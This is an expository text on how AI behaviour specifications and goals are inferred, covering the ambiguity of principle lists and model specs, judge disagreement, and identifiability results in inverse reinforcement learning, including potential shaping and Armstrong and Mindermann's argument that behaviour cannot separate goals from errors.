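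Two different lists can also reproduce the same data about equally well. On PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in diverse demographic groups, a list from DeepSeek v3.1 matched 65.7% of new choices and a list from GPT-4o-mini matched 66.0%. DeepSeek's list favored responses that showed understanding of the user's concern or stayed in character. GPT-4o-mini's list favored responses that invited further discussion or gave practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked this example because the scores were close, so it doesn't show how often such different lists perform alike. Each list also failed to match about a third of the choices, so the two could be very different partial explanations. Still, someone who saw only one list might conclude that they knew what these people valued.

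The refined principles come from a method that tests each candidate on a small sample of pairs and discards those that rarely apply or are rarely right. The discoverer then rewrites borderline principles after seeing examples where they succeeded and failed. Many of the new principles include exceptions. For example, one is to follow numerical limits precisely unless this would introduce factual errors. Agreement between the model judge and the majority vote rose to 78.4%, and the majority vote became almost as accurate as the judge. This suggests that the judge's earlier advantage came partly from filling gaps in vague principles. The evidence is modest because each agreement figure has a margin of error of about four points. Refinement also made the models slightly less likely to agree on whether a principle applied at all, perhaps because the new wording was more complex.

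### Accurate or brief

Even a list of two principles, such as "prefer the more accurate response" and "prefer the shorter response", can leave a decision open. Suppose one user asks at what temperature water boils. The shorter response is "100°C", and the longer one gives 99.97°C at standard atmospheric pressure and adds that it drops at high altitude. Another user asks on a Sunday when the last train leaves. The shorter response is "11:40", and the longer one says it leaves at 11:40 on weekdays but 10:50 on Sundays.

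| How the executor combines the principles | Boiling point | Last train |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy always comes first | longer | longer |
| Brevity always comes first | shorter | shorter |
| Each principle gets one vote | tie | tie |
| Accuracy comes first only if the error could affect what the user does | shorter | longer |

All four executors follow the list, and they would all choose the same response whenever the shorter one was also more accurate. No one could tell them apart from a record containing only such pairs. Most people would probably want the last row, but the two principles give no reason to prefer it.

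An executor that counts votes needs a way to break ties, and the tie-break rule can decide the outcome. The majority vote in Clifford and colleagues' study broke ties by choosing whichever response was labeled A. Repeating a principle can also change the result. If the list also included "prefer the response with fewer factual errors", accuracy would have two votes and win both cases. The new principle adds almost nothing to the meaning of the list, and an executor that always put brevity first would ignore it.

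Some formats make it harder than others to write out how the principles combine. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the votes, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endings to represent a majority vote of d principles, where d is odd. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384. A priority vote needs only 2d + 1 endings, or 59, even if some principles don't apply. An observer who looks only for short flowcharts will therefore tend to find a ranking, even if the demonstrator was weighing many small considerations.

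Writing down a ranking doesn't ensure that the executor will follow it. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values for each model from its answers. They then put each model's ranking in its prompt and had it choose between actions in moral dilemmas. The ranking did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to its stated priorities. A few models improved, but many got worse, including the Claude models. Earlier work they cite found that this kind of prompt helped much more with three values than with six. A ranking also doesn't specify how much privacy a small gain in truthfulness is worth, or which of the 16 values a particular action serves.

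### Stress-testing a published specification

AI companies write much longer documents than these lists to describe how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts in these documents. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Writing it would follow the user's instructions but might be bad for the business.

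The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly leaned one way, and kept more than 300,000 varied scenarios for analysis. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to each one. Another model scored every response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, using whichever value had the larger spread. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

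Models from different companies learn from different specifications, so this disagreement may not come from a gap in any one of them. A better test used five OpenAI models and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Three models from different companies read the full document and judged whether each response complied. A majority of the judges found that all five responses did not comply in 9.7% of the scenarios where the responses differed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they were most alike.

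If five very different responses all fail, perhaps no response could pass. Zhang and colleagues describe requests for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate uses in research. Providing it violated the document's safety principles, and refusing violated its principle of assuming users' good intentions. This example supports the link between disagreement and contradictions in the text, but the higher failure rate doesn't prove it, because scenarios that divide the models may also be harder, and all five models may have missed an acceptable response.

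Sometimes the text allowed very different responses. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused. Some suggested safer forms of protection, while others offered nothing, but the judges found them all compliant. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the writers wanted. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between details that a writer expects the reader to infer, leaves to the reader's judgment, or doesn't care about. If the writers didn't care whether a refusal included safer alternatives, the gap does no harm. If they expected models to infer that it should, the refusals without alternatives were mistakes that the text failed to prevent.

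The judges were executors too, and they often disagreed. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. For example, one parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant because leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. The 9.7% figure rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail a response.

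One-sentence rules can also produce different decisions. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 such rules from a constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether responses complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of scenarios.

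### What to add to the principles

A list of principles can be improved by assessing its text. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) assesses inferred constitutions by criteria that include generality, clarity and coherence, drawn from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. These criteria can expose a vague or contradictory principle. But "prefer the more accurate response" and "prefer the shorter response" are both general and fairly clear, and they still don't decide which answer to give about boiling water when the more accurate one is longer. A specification has to settle such cases, so it needs an order of priority, a statement of scope, worked cases and a named executor.

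The order of priority determines which principle wins in a conflict. The scope defines when each principle applies and what it excludes. For the two users above, a suitable text might be: "Accuracy comes first if an error could affect what the user does. Otherwise, prefer the shorter response." The executor must still decide which errors could affect the user, so the writer should include the train and the boiling water as worked cases, with the right choice for each. Like legal precedents, worked cases also help a reader judge similar cases that the general wording doesn't clearly cover.

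There is good evidence that this kind of detail makes executors more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) reports a test at Cisco on three categories of harmful conversation. The test compared a one-paragraph definition of each category with a long document that listed required elements, decision steps, exclusions and worked examples. The document on harassment ran to over 300 lines. Much of the improvement came from exclusions, such as those for fiction with no real target and hostility toward an AI. With the short definitions, models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations, depending on the model and category. With the long documents, the figure was below 3 for the stronger models, and the largest reduction was 57-fold. The added detail didn't make up for a weak executor, since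 GPT-5.4 Nano still disagreed about ten times as often as the stronger models.

People also found the long documents hard to apply. Three people who had read the document on nonviolent crime were not unanimous on 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three models. The rates for harassment were much closer, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models. Berlin and Swanda found that people often filed a conversation under a neighboring category or reacted to alarming language without working through the decision steps. The models' agreement doesn't prove they were right, because models with similar training can share a misreading.

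An instruction on how to read the text can help too. He et al. took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and gave the models one of twelve reading strategies based on legal practice, such as interpreting a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Naming a strategy usually reduced disagreement, but only a few strategies worked for the rule about humanity's benefit. The models also have to interpret the strategy, as Kripke's skeptic would point out, and this may be one reason the results varied. An extra rule can still be useful if executors agree more about its meaning than about the meaning of the original.

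The specification should also say who or what applies it and how, because a change in either may change the decisions even if the text stays the same. For a language model, this means recording the exact version, the prompt around the text, and what happens when repeated runs give different answers. For people, it means stating who decides and who hears appeals.

The named executor's decisions shouldn't settle every case, though. If the rule is whatever a particular model decides, the model can never be wrong, just as a person who forgets to carry can never be wrong if her habits define what she means by "plus". Worked cases with agreed answers provide a standard independent of the executor, at least for the cases they cover. A company that replaces its model can run the new one on all of these cases before relying on it. If the new model selects "11:40" on a Sunday, the company knows it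 has to fix the text or choose a different model.

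## What actions reveal about the goal of a rational agent

A specification can also state what an agent is trying to achieve and leave the choice of actions to the agent. "It is trying to reach the customer" is much shorter than a list of the turns a delivery robot takes at every junction, and it lets us predict what the robot will do when a road closes. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of inferring such a goal from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a system learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from the policy to a reward function that explains it.

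The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces two reasons for inferring a reward from behavior to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The inferred reward might help explain how people and animals learn, and engineers could use it to build an agent that does well at the same task. Economists face a similar problem when they infer workers' preferences from the jobs they accept. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Kang (2026) proves that a standard economic model of such choices is equivalent to a common machine learning model. The economic model explains varied choices by private shocks to a person's preferences, while the machine learning model explains them by a bonus for variety, but no record of behavior could tell the two models apart.

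The results below assume that the agent pursues its goal well, or that the observer knows exactly how it falls short.

### A robot with three places to be

Suppose a delivery robot can be at the depot, in the street or at the customer's building. These places are its *states*, and it has two *actions*, forward and back. The *transitions* specify where each action leads. Going forward takes the robot from the depot to the street and from the street to the customer's building, and going back reverses these moves. If it tries to go back from the depot or forward from the customer's building, it stays where it is. The robot earns 8 points each time it reaches the customer's building or stays there, and nothing otherwise.

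A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. With γ = 0.5, staying at the customer's building forever is worth 8 + 4 + 2 + …, or 16 points. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the largest discounted total the robot can collect from there. The total for an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. At the depot, going forward is worth 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8, and staying is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. The best policy is to go forward in every state.

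An observer who sees this policy can't conclude that the robot cares about the customer. If every action earned the same reward c, every policy would earn c / (1 − γ) and so be optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent indifferent to everything may happen to act like one that isn't. They therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the reward isn't constant.

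Many other rewards also fit this behavior. A robot that earned 1 point for every forward action and nothing for going back would also go forward in every state, even though its reward wouldn't depend on customers.

### Potential shaping

Some changes to a reward leave the best actions the same in a systematic way. Assign any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state, and define a new reward:

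R' = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

This is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. To see why it doesn't affect the best actions, add up the extra terms along a route through states s0, s1, s2 and so on:

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, and the last positive term shrinks toward zero as the route gets longer, leaving only −Φ(s0). The total for every route from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best route stays the same.

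The table shows this for the robot, with potentials of 0 for the depot, −2 for the street and −20 for the customer's building. Each total is for a robot that acts optimally after the first action.

| State and action | Original reward | Original total | Shaped reward | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, forward | 0 | 8 | −1 | 8 |
| Depot, back | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Street, forward | 8 | 16 | 0 | 18 |
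| Street, back | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Customer, forward | 8 | 16 | 18 | 36 |
| Customer, back | 0 | 8 | 19 | 28 |

In every state, the immediate shaped reward is higher for going back than for going forward. Yet going forward still has the higher total, by the same margins as before: 4 points at the depot, 12 in the street and 8 at the customer's building. Someone who looked only at the shaped rewards might easily think the robot's goal was to return to the depot.

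### Rewards that the evidence cannot separate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general method for describing this ambiguity. For each kind of evidence, they group together the rewards that would produce exactly the same evidence. With unlimited data, an observer can tell which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

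If the robot always acts optimally, the groups are very large. They contain every reward that makes the same actions best, whatever the margins.

A *noisily rational* agent reveals more, because it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × total), where β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. With β = 0.5, the robot at the depot goes forward with odds of e^(0.5 × 4), or about 7 to 1. The shaped reward gives the same odds because the margin is still 4. Doubling the original reward doubles the margin and raises the odds to about 55 to 1. The reward of 1 point per forward action gives only 1.6 to 1, and a constant reward gives even odds. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if rewards depend only on the state and the action, the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping. Their result requires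 knowing β, since doubling the reward has the same effect on behavior as doubling β.

People can also provide evidence by saying which of two *trajectories*, or sequences of states and actions, is better. Suppose they make mistakes in the same noisy way. If they compare complete routes that all start at the depot, shaping changes both scores equally, so their choices don't reveal it. Comparing short fragments can reveal it. From the street, the original reward gives 8 points for one step forward and 0 for one step back, while the shaped reward gives 0 and 2, so the two rewards favor opposite steps.

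The next table shows which rewards an observer could distinguish from the original one, given unlimited data and a known noise level.

| Alternative reward | Optimal actions | Noisily rational actions | Noisy comparisons of complete routes | Noisy comparisons of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | no | no | no | yes |
| Original reward doubled | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 point per forward action | no | yes | yes | yes |
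| Constant reward | no | yes | yes | yes |

Noisy comparisons of fragments of behavior determine the reward for every possible transition exactly. Perfectly accurate comparisons would reveal less, because they show only which fragment is better, while the frequency of mistakes also shows by how much. This advantage depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form, and real people's mistakes probably don't follow that form exactly.

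Records of routes also can't determine rewards for situations the agent never encounters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. For agents that get a bonus for variety, the reward is identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes to cases with zero probability.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

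Ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward in the group gives the same result. The shaped reward works as well as the original for planning the robot's best route between the same three places with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish copying an agent, which only requires the inferred reward to help produce the right behavior, from understanding what the agent wants, which requires it to capture the agent's real intentions.

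Evidence that is enough for one use can be too little for another. Suppose three outcomes score 10, 6 and 0 under one reward and 10, 4 and 0 under another. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes give the same ranking under both rewards. But an even chance of the best or the worst outcome is worth 5 points, so an agent choosing between that gamble and the middle outcome should take the middle outcome under the first reward and the gamble under the second.

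Using the reward in a new environment is riskier still. Suppose that going forward from the street succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the robot back to the depot. Apart from the value of each destination, the robot's behavior depends only on the average reward for trying. An average of 9 points could mean 10 for success and 0 for failure, or 0 for success and 90 for failure. In a city where the attempt succeeds half the time, the average would be 5 in the first case and 45 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state and an action's transitions change, behavior in the old environment puts essentially no constraint on the action's average reward in the new one.

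### The formula for every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a policy when the agent is *entropy-regularized*. Such an agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, with a weight λ on the bonus. It takes every action sometimes and better ones more often. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let v(s) be the value of a state, including future bonuses. The total for an action is

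Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[v(next state)],

where E means the average over possible next states. The agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each action, is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − v(s)) / λ).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(next state)].

An observer who knows the policy, the transitions, γ and λ can calculate the first term but doesn't know v. Cao and colleagues show that for any function v, the formula produces a reward for which the observed policy is the agent's best policy. With this reward, Q(s, a) is λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The value of a state for this kind of agent is λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), summed over actions. This equals v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which is v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. The chosen v therefore satisfies the equation for the value function, which has only one solution, so v is the value function and the best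 policy is the one observed.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy contains only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n unknown numbers, one value of v for each state. The delivery robot has six rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain free.

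This is the same ambiguity as in potential shaping. Replacing v with v − Φ in the formula adds γE[Φ(next state)] − Φ(state) to the reward. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that shaping leaves an entropy-regularized agent's policy unchanged and lowers the value of each state by Φ.

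Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. Kang discusses the classic economics assumption that the observer already knows the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. This provides one equation per state, enough to determine v. If we knew that the delivery robot received no reward for going back, we could reject the shaped reward, which gives 2 points for going back from the street.

### Two discount factors or two environments

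Watching agents with the same reward but different discount factors can also help distinguish between possible rewards. For example, a second, more impatient robot might have a discount factor of 0.1. Under the original reward, it would still set out from the depot. Under the shaped reward in the table, it would stay there forever, because the 1-point penalty for setting out would outweigh the heavily discounted rewards ahead. Its behavior would therefore distinguish between the two rewards, which the first robot's behavior could not do.

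A change in the environment can do the same. Suppose a locked gate traps the robot at the customer's building whichever action it takes. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only the immediate reward matters. The robot would go forward under the original reward (8 points against 0) but try to go back under the shaped one (19 against 18).

This test assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the shaped reward also depended on where the robot ended up, the failed attempt to leave would earn only 10 points, and the robot would go forward in both cases. This kind of shaping doesn't change the best actions in any environment with the same discount factor.

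Cao and colleagues prove that observing two entropy-regularized agents with the same reward can be enough to identify that reward up to a constant, if the agents' discount factors or environments differ in the right way. Each agent has its own version of the formula, with its own unknown v. Because the reward is the same, setting the two versions equal gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, with two unknowns for each state.

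Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a computer can check. Let |S| be the number of states and I the identity matrix, and let T1(a) and T2(a) be the tables of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. For each action, write the block

[ I − γ1T1(a)   I − γ2T2(a) ]

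and stack these blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

rank = 2|S| − 1.

The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2|S| unknowns, and one always remains free because adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior. The condition therefore requires a rank of 2|S| − 1. The delivery robots with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.1 meet it because their six equations have a rank of 5, which is 2 × 3 − 1. Rolland and colleagues found that in a grid with 100 squares, changing either how often moves went astray or the discount factor was also enough to meet the condition.

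The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the policies and transitions. If the two environments are nearly identical, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward, so a rank computed from limited data may be misleading. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

Sometimes we can't fully identify the reward no matter how many agents we observe. Suppose the delivery robot's reward includes a bonus for sunny days. The robot can't affect the weather, so the bonus never affects its choices, and we can't detect it from the robot's behavior. Rolland and colleagues prove that any such outside variable prevents full identification if its changes depend only on its own previous value. But this ambiguity can be harmless. In a grid with changing winds, observing four agents that faced different wind patterns didn't identify the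 reward, yet the inferred reward still gave the best policy under a new wind pattern. In general, observing agents in two environments is enough to act well in a third if observing an agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward.

Assuming that the reward has a particular form can also help identify it. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons outside its control. The model had 400 states, and the equations had a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to determine the reward. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (the company's output, existing capital and new investment), the equations determined the weights exactly. The assumption was true in the simulation, but an observer of a real company might leave out something that its managers care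 about.

### Choosing where to watch

An observer who can change the environment can create informative cases instead of waiting for them. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square called x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, that lies on some of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show that y is rewarding. Another maze can show that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which helps show how much more it values x.

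If the observer can set the transitions freely, a few experiments are enough to find the reward for each state, up to a choice of units and an added constant. The observer first pairs up the states and has the agent choose between the two in each pair. The winners are paired again until only the best state remains, and a similar contest finds the worst. For each of the other states, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Each experiment tests all these states at once, and adjusting the odds after each choice halves the uncertainty about each state's reward. With 100 states, it takes about seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to place all the others within 1% of the range from worst to best.

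Real observers have much less control, so Amin and Singh also tested a method that could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. In each round, the method looked for the maze whose least informative response would still rule out the most possible rewards. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square averaged 0.27 points, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With one maze, the error was above 5 points even when the researchers kept the best result from many mazes and settings. These figures come from simulated agents that always acted optimally and revealed what they would do in every square.

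### Adding instructions to demonstrations

Asking for a short instruction may take less work than rebuilding the environment. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee around a laptop. The person may want to keep the mug away from the laptop or close to someone sitting nearby. If the person also says "Stay away from the laptop", the robot can learn which parts of the scene matter from the instruction and how to move from the demonstration.

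*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combined demonstrations with written instructions. A language model read each instruction and marked which of 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant, such as the coordinates of the laptop. During training, the researchers randomly changed the irrelevant numbers and penalized the reward model if its score changed. Compared with an earlier method that only gave the instruction to the reward model, this method was up to 15% better at predicting which of two movements a simulated person would prefer, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

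Deleting the numbers marked irrelevant worked poorly, because the language model sometimes marked the wrong ones and the reward model could not recover the missing information. Such mistakes did less harm with the penalty. On a real robot, the new method's trajectories fell short of the best available ones by 45% less than the earlier method's did.

Instructions can be ambiguous too. When a person says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to the same place to infer what the person was avoiding. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the correct full instruction 76.4% of the time. With clarified instructions, 71% of the numbers the model marked as relevant were relevant, up from 53%, but it marked slightly fewer of the relevant numbers, 88% instead of 91%. Reward models trained on the clarified instructions did better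 on preferences they had not seen. But the researchers trained them on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

### Putting the goal into words

Some of this ambiguity disappears when we write the goal in ordinary language. "Reach the customer and stay there" doesn't specify units or a constant bonus, so it describes the doubled reward as well as the original one. But shaping can still make an accurate description misleading. A literal description of the shaped reward in the table would be that the robot gets more reward for going back than for going forward, and most readers would then expect it to go back. A useful description should include what the agent wants for its own sake and leave out rewards that only guide it there. The writer can't distinguish the two from the agent's policy in one environment, so they need evidence from elsewhere,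 such as a second environment or the person who built the robot.

Writing the reward as code makes it readable but doesn't solve this problem. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions in Python from demonstrations, without a description of the task. On simple grid-world tasks, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for a perfect score on new data. A perfect score means only that the function rates every state from the expert demonstrations above every state from unsuccessful behavior, and many different functions could do that. In a task that involved opening a matching door, agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

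In another task, opening two doors, agents got stuck until the researchers had the language model add shaping terms to guide them. The agents then learned much faster, but someone reading the finished code would have to work out which lines described the goal and which only guided learning.

The rank condition doesn't apply directly to sentences, because a sentence like "Deliver parcels quickly" doesn't give a number for each state and action until an executor interprets it. Ordinary language still narrows the hypothesis class, much as the three known quantities did for the company, because people usually describe goals by a few familiar things, such as speed, cost and safety. This makes a goal easier to infer from a short record, but the description may leave out something the agent cares about.

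Comparing environments applies better to written specifications. After watching the agent in only the first maze, an observer could write "It goes to x by a shortest path, and it may also value y." After the later mazes, the observer could add "It prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4." This description is longer than "It wants to reach x", but it helps the reader better predict what the agent will do if someone moves the walls again.

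## Why actions alone cannot separate goals from errors

Inferring a goal is much harder when the observer doesn't know how well the agent pursues it. The results about the delivery robot assumed that the robot always takes the best action or makes random mistakes at a known rate. People also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to work out what they want and where they go wrong at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't separate people's goals from their errors, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.

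"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a planner p paired with a reward function R, which together produce the policy π = p(R). R contains everything the person wants, and p contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The argument assumes an observer who already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. No real observer knows that much, and further observation would not teach the assumed observer anything.

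### Any goal fits any behavior

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The policy therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

Watching the agent in a second environment can often reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it doesn't help separate goals from errors, because the planner in the proof can produce the observed actions in the second environment too.

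Armstrong and Mindermann point out three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

1. The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero for everything.
2. The planner is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other action.
3. The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other.

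The third pair is the second with both signs reversed, and any other pair (p, R) can be reversed in the same way. The reversed planner, −p, flips the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, it therefore acts on R, so (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R).

A beginner at chess moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it, and goes on to lose. The table gives five explanations. Most people would choose the first. The next three are the degenerate pairs, and the fifth is the first with both signs reversed.

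| Planner | Reward | What the queen move was |
|---|---|---|
| Aims for reward but overlooks pawn captures | Winning | A mistake |
| Makes her usual moves whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Neither good nor bad |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for the move she makes in each position | Exactly what she wanted |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the move she makes in each position | The worst move available |
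| Aims for the opposite of the reward and overlooks pawn captures | Losing | A lucky accident |

All five explanations predict the same move in every position, but they call for very different help. A coach who believed the first would warn her about the pawn, one who believed the third would have nothing to teach her, and one who believed the last would help her lose faster.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

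Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior based on description length won't reject the degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived, because their descriptions are shorter than the reasonable pair's.

The first half of this argument is a proof. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so a program that produces the pair needs only a few extra instructions to produce the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. Writing K for description length, this gives

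K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest pair that fits) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so the lengths of (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c.

The second half is informal. A reasonable pair matches human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong, and it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs leave all of this out. People from different cultures also explain the same behavior differently, which suggests the policy doesn't determine which pair people will find reasonable.

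There is a good objection to this half. The reasonable pair may be long, but a human's policy is long too. If people's actions come from something like goals and biases, the reasonable pair might be the shortest way to produce the policy, and the degenerate pairs, which also have to contain the policy, would be slightly longer. One answer is that the reasonable pair has to provide both the policy and the details of the biases, so it must be longer unless a short program can extract those details from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, but nobody has found the shortest program for a person's behavior either, so we can't compare the two lengths.

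The first half is also weaker than it sounds, because a difference of c bits can matter a lot. If reversing both signs took ten bits, a prior based on description length would favor the original pair by 1,024 to 1. But which version is shorter depends on the programming language, and no observation could correct a wrong choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could give the reasonable pair a one-symbol name and make every other pair extremely long, but choosing that language would mean assuming in advance which pair is right.

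Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the first degenerate pair, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but it could still allow a combination that uses the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

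The same argument could be made against relying on simplicity in science, since physicists can also rewrite a theory in a contrived form that makes the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* accepts that no data would ever change the relative probability of two such theories, but points out that this doesn't matter for prediction, because either theory will do. The difference does matter for preferences. We can predict the chess player's next move without choosing among the five explanations, but her coach has to choose among them to know how to help her.

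### The cost of a wrong guess

*Regret* is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy would have. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a lower limit on regret for agents that may receive false reward signals, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to someone who wants to help a person with unknown goals. Whatever policy h the helper follows,

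largest regret of h under any reward ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any reward.

Let R be the reward function with the largest gap between the best policy's total reward, M, and the worst policy's, m. If the helper's policy earns V under R, it earns −V under −R. Its regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one is half of that or more.

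Suppose a chess player who wants to win scores 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and these scores are reversed for a player who wants to lose. A helper who takes over the game without knowing which the player wants can play for a draw, which scores 1 point less than the best result in either case. Winning the game gives the best result if the player wants to win, but scores 2 points less than the best result, the largest possible gap, if the player wants to lose.

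The bound assumes that every reward function is possible. An observer who knows the player does not want to lose no longer faces this dilemma. The bound also concerns the worst case, so a helper with a sensible prior may do much better on average.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Proved |
| The helper may suffer half the maximum regret | Proved, if every reward function is possible |
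| Degenerate pairs are close to the shortest pair | Proved, for languages that need few bits for the extra instructions |
| Reversing both signs barely changes the length | Proved, under the same condition |
| Ordinary programming languages meet this condition | Argued, and very plausible |
| The reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest | Conjecture, with informal arguments |

### Where people get the missing assumptions

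People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. These *normative assumptions*, as they call them, concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. For instance, most people assume that someone who sits down to play chess wants to win and that beginners overlook captures.

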